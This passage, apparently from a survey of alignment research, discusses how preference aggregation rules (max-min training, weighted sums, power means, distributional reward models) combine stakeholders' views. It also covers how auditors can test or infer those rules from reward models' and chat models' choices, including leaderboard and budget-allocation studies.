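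Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that max-min training also performs poorly when the worst-off group has contributed few labels. A reward model trained only on a small group's labels is inaccurate, and giving that group priority does not make it more accurate. *SharedRep-RLHF* therefore trains a shared layer on everyone's labels and keeps only a small component specific to each group. The next table gives the minority's average score on two simulated tasks.

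| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews: max-min | Film reviews: shared layer | Maths answers: max-min | Maths answers: shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The shared layer helped with film reviews at every minority proportion, but with maths answers the original method did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. The original method also scored higher with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which a shortage of labels cannot explain. Training runs may therefore vary more than the small reported margins of error suggest. By design, the groups shared a preference for short reviews in one task and for correct answers in the other, so the results do not show how the method would handle groups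 with little in common.

Strict max-min training can also be unstable. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) applied the same objective to tasks instead of people and found that the weight on the worst task quickly approached one, leaving almost none for the others. *MPO* (2025) reports that training is unstable when it balances competing objectives and that using several reward models takes more resources, so it combines preferences after training. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the max-min objective while the model generates an answer, so a developer can change the objectives without retraining.

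According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues (2024) learned separate rewards for each party and trained policies under three different rules, the sum, the product and the minimum. Brodkey and colleagues contrast their guarantees, which compare every group with the best fixed lottery for that group, with methods that protect only the worst-off group. A similar comparison for X, Y and Z divides each score by that stakeholder's best available score. Y then has the highest minimum ratio, at 0.67, against 0.58 for Z and 0.18 for X. Doubling one stakeholder's scale would not change these ratios, but they still depend on where zero lies.

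### The dispute over fixed weights

Fixing the weights arguably only moves the dispute to the choices behind them. For DECOMPR, someone has to decide how much a soft preference counts compared with a hard constraint, how much conflicts matter and what value τ takes. Zheng and colleagues concede that their weights may not be uniquely correct. The rule also lets travellers gain influence by describing their preferences as requirements. In the illustrative example, each additional hard constraint multiplies a traveller's weight relative to the others by about 1.65.

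Leaving the weights to a language model can also bias the result. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested language models that had to allocate resources among people and found that they strongly tended to maximise the total, often causing severe inequality. Social persuasion and constraints on the models' reasoning easily changed their allocations. A developer who doesn't choose a rule may therefore get one that changes with the wording of the request.

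The reply to this objection is that explicit weights make the dispute visible, which is also why Freedman prefers a jury to pooled reward training. If the weights and scores are published, stakeholder 3 can calculate that X beats Y only because their own weight is below 5/13, and can argue for a higher weight. Fixing the weights before any answers exist also prevents a developer from adjusting them to favour a particular answer.

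This reply justifies publishing weights, but it doesn't make any particular weights fair or give the people affected a say in them. Publishing the weights without the scales is also inadequate, because a reader who sees equal weights could miss that one stakeholder has half the influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that max-min training, Nash learning and maximal lotteries make the aggregation rule more explicit, but that some of these connections rest on preprints and are not yet settled practice. Publishing the objective used in max-min training still doesn't reveal the effective weights, which depend on the available answers and the zero point of each group's reward.

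## Recovering the implicit ranking from a system's choices

Developers rarely publish the weights and scales behind a system's rankings, but outsiders can learn something about them from its choices. In an axiom audit, the auditor gives the system a known profile and records its ranking. The auditor then changes one thing about the input and checks whether the ranking responds as the axiom requires.

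| Axiom | What the auditor changes | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Two stakeholders trade preferences. | The ranking changes. |
| Neutrality | Two options trade names everywhere. | The ranking does anything other than trade the two names. |
| Independence (deletion test) | A third option appears or disappears. | The order of the first two options changes. |
| Independence (Arrow's condition) | Some stakeholders move a third option, but nobody reorders the first two. | The order of the first two options changes. |
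| Pareto efficiency | The auditor includes an option that every stakeholder likes less than another. | The less-liked option ranks level or higher. |

Suppose an auditor describes the five voters' ballots to a chatbot and asks for a group ranking of the colours. An answer of red, blue, green matches the Borda count, while blue, red, green matches both Copeland and Kemeny. The auditor then swaps the ballots of voters 1 and 5. A different ranking is evidence against anonymity only if the chatbot reliably repeats its first answer to the original prompt. The auditor should also try several wordings, because Zheng and colleagues found that rewording a plan changes a judge's implicit weights.

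A single violation shows that a deterministic system does not satisfy an axiom, but passing tests can only put an upper bound on how often it violates the axiom. If a system passes on 400 randomly drawn profiles, an auditor can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.75% of profiles drawn the same way. It might still fail more often on other kinds of profile.

A finished reward model is harder to audit because it takes no profile as input. The voters' preferences entered through the training labels, so testing anonymity or Arrow's condition means changing those labels and training again. The deletion test is easy to run but uninformative, because a standard reward model scores each answer without seeing the others. Removing green after training cannot change the order of red and blue, even if the presence of green in the training data determined that order. An outsider who ran only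 this test would wrongly conclude that the system satisfies independence.

Outsiders can test Pareto efficiency properly because *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* states it as a condition on one reward function and one profile. An auditor can collect new judgments from the stakeholders, keep the pairs on which they all agree, and compare the rewards for the two answers in each pair. Some of the answers should come from outside the training data, since Hollender and Kraiczy point out that developers use reward models to compare such answers.

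### Published tests

Nobody seems to have published a full axiom audit of a deployed reward model. In several experiments, researchers ran a single test on models they had trained themselves. They removed green from the colour question, added near-copies of an answer, or counted the unanimous preferences that a model reversed on the Habermas Machine data. Jha's comparison of experts with crowdworkers changed who voted, so it tested representation rather than anonymity. The case against standard reward modelling on neutrality and Arrow's condition seems to rest only on proofs and calculations.

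The closest thing to a full audit concerns small neural networks that pick election winners. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, trained three kinds of network to imitate the Borda count, the Copeland rule and plurality voting. The elections had up to 77 voters and seven options. For each axiom, they sampled 400 profiles to which it applied and calculated the share on which the network passed:

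- For anonymity, they reordered the voters 50 times per profile and checked that the winners stayed the same.
- For neutrality, they renamed the options 50 times and checked that the winners' names changed accordingly.
- For independence, they took each pair of a winner and a loser and built 256 new profiles in which every voter kept that pair in the same order. The loser had to keep losing in all of them.
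- For Pareto efficiency, they checked that no option won if every voter preferred some other option to it.

The networks imitated the three rules accurately but markedly violated anonymity, which all three rules satisfy on every profile. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this. Adding training examples that illustrated an axiom did not make the networks follow it better. Training them directly on axiom satisfaction did, and it produced new voting rules that often satisfied the axioms better than existing ones.

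A network's pass rate for independence means little on its own, because Arrow's theorem implies that any rule meeting his other conditions violates independence for some sets of votes. Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite a result that, with three voters and three options, an anonymous rule satisfies independence between 1.3% and 25.5% of the time. They therefore compare each network's rate with that of the rule it imitates.

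Comparing a network's choices with those of known voting rules can also reveal what it has learned. In an earlier experiment, Burka and colleagues trained a network on the winners of plurality elections with three options and seven voters. It agreed with plurality 86% of the time and with the Borda count 95% of the time.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes extending such tests to whole AI systems. It models a system's behaviour from input to output as a voting rule and measures how far the system satisfies each axiom. It uses a stricter version of Pareto efficiency than the one in the table, under which a system must not select an outcome if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. A system that maximises the lowest score passes the usual test but can fail this one.

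### Bounding the hidden weights

If a system combines stakeholders' scores, each choice also limits the weights it could be using. Suppose it chooses by a weighted sum, with weight w on stakeholder 3 and the rest split equally between the other two. In the earlier example, answer X scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10, and Y scores 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50, so X beats Y only if w is below 5/13, or about 0.385.

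Now let answer P give everyone 0.6, and let Q give the three stakeholders 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. If the system picks P over Q, then

$$0.6 > 0.75 - 0.45w, \quad\text{so}\quad w > \tfrac13$$

A system that picks both X and P therefore gives stakeholder 3 a weight between 0.333 and 0.385.

The auditor can narrow this range with further questions. If one answer gives everyone a score of c and another gives the first two stakeholders a and the third b, the system is indifferent between them when w = (a − c)/(a − b). For example, the choice between P and an answer with scores of 0.78, 0.78 and 0.28 depends on whether w is above 0.36. Each question can halve the range, so five more would narrow it to about 0.0016.

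The range is this narrow only because of the assumption that stakeholders 1 and 2 have equal weights. Without that assumption, the choices of X and P allow weights from 0.25 to 0.43 for stakeholder 3, from 0 to 0.6 for stakeholder 1, and from 0 to 0.75 for stakeholder 2.

The calculation also depends on the scores, so an auditor who misjudges how well Q serves stakeholder 3 gets the wrong bound. Even with accurate scores, the auditor cannot tell from the choices whether the system gives a stakeholder more weight or scales up that stakeholder's scores. With equal weights, the system would make the same two choices if it multiplied stakeholder 3's scores by any number between 1 and 1.25. If no set of weights fits all the choices, the system may not use a weighted sum, but the scores could also be wrong or the choices partly random.

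### Several rules for the same choices

The choices of X and P rule out several simple rules. The product and the minimum would both pick Y over X. Majority voting would pick X over Y but Q over P, because two of the three stakeholders prefer Q. Lexicographic priority fails too, since no stakeholder prefers both X to Y and P to Q.

However, the choices do not establish that stakeholder 3 has extra weight. An equally weighted power mean (the family that includes the average, the product and the minimum) also fits them if its exponent ρ is between about 0.77 and 1. P and Q have the same average, and any ρ below 1 favours the more equal of the two. The system may therefore favour stakeholder 3, or it may slightly favour whoever is worst off, and these explanations have very different implications for stakeholders 1 and 2.

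The auditor can tell them apart by swapping the scores of stakeholders 1 and 3 in Q, which gives Q scores of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. A weighted sum with w above one third picks the changed Q over P, because the favoured stakeholder gets 0.8. The power mean still picks P. This swap applies the anonymity test to scores, so a violation is evidence of unequal weights or unequal scales.

### How much data it takes to learn the rule

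*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies how many past decisions an observer needs to predict a decision maker's future ones. It assumes that the observer knows everyone's utilities, which are all positive, and that the decision maker ranks options by a power mean in which people may have unequal weights. Let d be the number of people and p the exponent, called ρ above. The table shows how the amount of data needed for a fixed accuracy grows with d.

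| What the observer sees | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The power mean of each option | Does not grow with d | d log d |
| Which of two options the decision maker prefers | log d | d log d |

With known weights, the observer has only p to learn, so Pardeshi and colleagues were surprised that learning from comparisons requires more data as the group size d grows. The preferred option in a pair can switch back and forth as p rises, and a larger group allows more switches. They prove that the data required must grow logarithmically with d.

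Random errors multiply the data requirement by a further 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the probability that each recorded choice is wrong. This factor is about 1.6 for a 10% error rate and 25 for a 40% error rate.

These results describe growth rates and are a poor guide to how many questions to ask. With three people and known weights, the explicit bound guarantees a prediction error within ten percentage points of the best possible, with 95% confidence, only after about two million comparisons, or about twenty million if the weights are unknown. The bound covers every possible distribution of options, but an auditor who chooses the questions can learn much faster, as the halving procedure shows.

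The guarantee also covers only predictions, and an observer can predict well without finding the right p. Pardeshi and colleagues tested this with utility functions from an earlier project for 18 stakeholders of a food-donation charity. They simulated a decision maker with a known p and known weights, then tried to recover both from noisy comparisons. The estimated weights approached the true ones as the data increased and the noise fell. The estimates of p were much less consistent when the true value was −1.62 than when it was 1.62. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing a negative p has less effect on how well the rule fits the choices.

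The X, Y and Z example has the same problem, because Y ranks first for every exponent from about −20 to 0.77. The top choice alone therefore cannot distinguish a rule close to the average from one close to the minimum. An auditor who wants to know how a system treats its worst-off stakeholder needs comparisons on which these rules give different results.

### Disagreement behind a single reward

A single reward does not show whether people agree about an answer. In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores instead. In one version, answer a has a mean μ_a and a standard deviation σ_a, and the predicted chance that it beats b is

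$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training finds the means and deviations that make the labels most probable.

The extra parameter lets the model fit preferences that an ordinary reward cannot. For the five voters, suppose red has a mean of 1, green has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 0.2. Blue has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 10. The model predicts that blue beats red 58% of the time and green 62% of the time, and that red almost always beats green. The true shares are 60%, 60% and 100%, while the Bradley-Terry fit was wrong by 17.6 percentage points on every pair. Blue's large standard deviation also reflects the voters' disagreement about it, since three rank it first and two rank it last.

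To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_a^2]}$$

The rest is variation within each answer's own range, which they attribute to hidden context. They trained models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels, its harmlessness labels, and both together. A second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of score levels, gave the same pattern.

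| Training labels | r² with means and deviations | r² with fixed score levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two objectives lowered r² in both versions, although the models had no information about which objective produced each label. Prompt wording cannot explain the drop, because a reward model receives no instruction about how to judge the text. But the experiment created the disagreement by combining two sets of labelling instructions, so it shows that the method can detect conflicting objectives and is weaker evidence that it can detect conflicts between people. The two versions also give quite different r² values for the same labels, so a single value has no fixed interpretation.

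Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary reward training ranks answers by average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, under a mild condition on that noise. Large differences between the deviations suggest that the noise is not distributed the same way for every answer, so the ranking may not follow average utility.

A developer can also use the ranges to change the ranking. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each range instead of the mean, the harmful answer won on 20.3% of jailbreak prompts instead of 30.5% in the first version, and on 13.4% instead of 32.1% in the second. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by two percentage points in the first version and stayed the same in the second. Ranking by the mean had done worse than an ordinary reward model, which preferred the harmful answer on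 25.1% of the prompts, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking. The same change would be a different voting rule for the five voters, moving blue from first place to last.

### Which principles win

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, recovered rankings of principles from choices between answers. They used 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and two datasets of human safety preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one better followed each principle, or that neither did.

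Their first measure covers pairs of answers where at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other. It is the share of these pairs on which a person or model picks the answer that no principle favours. This is in effect a Pareto test with principles as voters, and it is strict because a single principle decides the pair if the rest are neutral.

The second measure uses the 15% to 20% of pairs on which principles conflict. Buyl and colleagues count how often each principle wins against each of the others, then fit a score to each principle so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one principle beats the other. They define the distance between two rankings as the share of pairs of principles that the rankings put in opposite orders. This distance is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed rankings and about 50% for unrelated rankings.

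The table gives the results for HH-RLHF first and PKU-SafeRLHF second.

| Source of the choices | Opposed the agreed principles | Distance from the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 28.9%, 14.4% | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8%, 13.6% | 14.3%, 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9%, 13.1% | 20.5%, 16.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model for each dataset | 21.0%, 18.3% | 28.4%, 36.3% |
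| Llama-3 language model after RLHF | 67.3%, 50.3% | 71.2%, 51.9% |
| Mistral language model after RLHF | 9.1%, 60.1% | 43.9%, 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6%, 7.7% | 52.8%, 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3%, 6.9% | 36.6%, 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7%, 0.9% | 35.1%, 25.1% |

The test of the most downloaded reward models comes closest to an outside Pareto audit of public reward models. Their violation rates of 21% and 18% may be too high, because some of the apparent violations may be GPT-4o's mistakes about the principles. GPT-4o's own near-perfect result is not evidence of better judgment, because its choices were checked against its own judgments about the principles.

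The Llama-3 and Mistral reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on these datasets ranked the principles much as the human labels did, but the language models trained with those rewards were at distances of 44% to 71% from the human ranking. RLHF had slightly increased the distance in all four cases, though by less than the statistical uncertainty. A reward model's ranking is therefore a poor predictor of the ranking of the chat model trained on it.

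Part of this gap may come from how the preferences were measured. The reward models scored each answer directly, while the language models read both answers and were asked which was better. A chat model's answer to that question can differ from what it tends to write. The language models also saw only one question template, so their choices may reflect its wording rather than a stable ranking. Llama-3's 67% is particularly odd, because choosing at random would oppose the agreed principles only half the time.

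Instructions also affect human rankings. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate human labels for helpfulness, safety and overall preference. The ranking recovered from the helpfulness labels was 25.6% away from the overall one, and the safety ranking was 32.1% away. The rankings recovered from GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 were all at least as close to the overall human ranking as the human helpfulness ranking was.

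The scores involve a further aggregation step, a Bradley-Terry fit that gives more weight to pairs of principles that conflict more often. A principle's rank can therefore depend on which conflicts the dataset contains, just as red's place depended on how often green appeared. In the ranking fitted to HH-RLHF's human labels, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty are at the top, and being helpful is near the bottom. That order suits data collected to judge harmlessness and may not describe the annotators' values in general.

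### Sharing out work

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* tests chat models as allocators. In each of 63 simulations, a chat model assigned 50 tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. Receiving a task counted as a benefit, like being given paid work. Efficiency was the number of successes relative to cost. Fairness was one minus the Gini coefficient, so it was 1 when every recipient got the same number of tasks. The overall score was efficiency times fairness, which makes the leaderboard a product rule. The table compares three of the 20 chat models with three simple strategies.

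| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Favour recipients with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Favour recipients with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

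Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. The paper calls most of the models utilitarian, but the strategy that directly pursued efficiency scored 122, and no chat model scored much more than half of that. Most of the inequality in the models' choices added little efficiency, so it is weak evidence of a utilitarian rule.

The paper's other results suggest a different explanation. The models began with a public rating of each recipient, and several of the low scorers kept following these ratings instead of the recipients' actual results. The models also had access to only the three most recent turns, which made it harder to learn who performed well. An allocator with egalitarian aims and poor information could make the same choices as one that aimed only to maximize output.

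Prompt changes had large effects on fairness. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain its choices in one sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening penalties for inequality raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23, about the gap between the fairest and least fair of the 20 models. Across ten models, threats and promised rewards each raised fairness by 0.08 on average. No model became as fair as random choice under any of these prompts. Chat models' unequal allocation of work in this simulation is therefore fairly stable, but their order on the leaderboard may change with the prompt.

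### Dividing a national budget

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. Each model answered six times per country, which gave 48 budgets. The prompt listed 72 spending categories in 12 areas, along with the country's main problems.

Some choices were consistent across runs. Claude gave pensions an average of 25.6% of Spain's budget, with a standard deviation of only 0.76 percentage points, while GPT-4o gave them 7.9%. Other choices varied more. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24%. Consistency also depended on the country, as Claude's standard deviation for pensions rose to 3.78 points in Germany.

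Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán also report that the differences between models are statistically significant, but the tests look wrong. One comparison of two models has a test statistic of 555, although the maximum for six runs against six is 36. Categories within a single budget seem to have been counted as separate runs, which makes the p-values unreliable.

They conclude that the models share an implicit social policy, which gives a smaller share to pensions and larger shares to housing and employment than actual European spending does. They attribute this to how prominent each subject is in public debate, and so in the training data. There are two simpler explanations. The prompt mentioned housing problems in both countries and youth unemployment in Spain, which could have raised those shares directly. The models may also have spread money across the 72 listed categories, so the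 next table compares the models' averages with an equal amount for each category.

| Area | Categories listed | Equal amount per category | Average of the four models | Reference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 5 | 6.9% | 14–15% | 40–45% |
| Health | 11 | 15.3% | about 19% | 25–30% |
| Housing | 7 | 9.7% | 8–9% | 1–3% |
| Employment | 7 | 9.7% | about 11% | 5–6% |
| Family | 6 | 8.3% | about 6% | 8–10% |

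In all five areas, the models' average is closer to the equal division than to the reference. The reference shares are also hard to compare with the models' budgets, because these five areas and disability make up about 94% of the reference total. That leaves little for education, justice and the environment, all of which the models had to fund.

The two country descriptions provide a limited test of sensitivity to the prompt. GPT-4o and DeepSeek divided both budgets almost identically. Claude gave more to pensions than to health in Spain and the reverse in Germany. But every run used the same template and list of categories, so the study measures consistency across repeated runs rather than across wordings. An auditor could split pensions into ten categories and merge housing into one without changing what the money is for. If the shares followed the number of categories, the budgets would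 reflect the models' sensitivity to clones more than a social policy.
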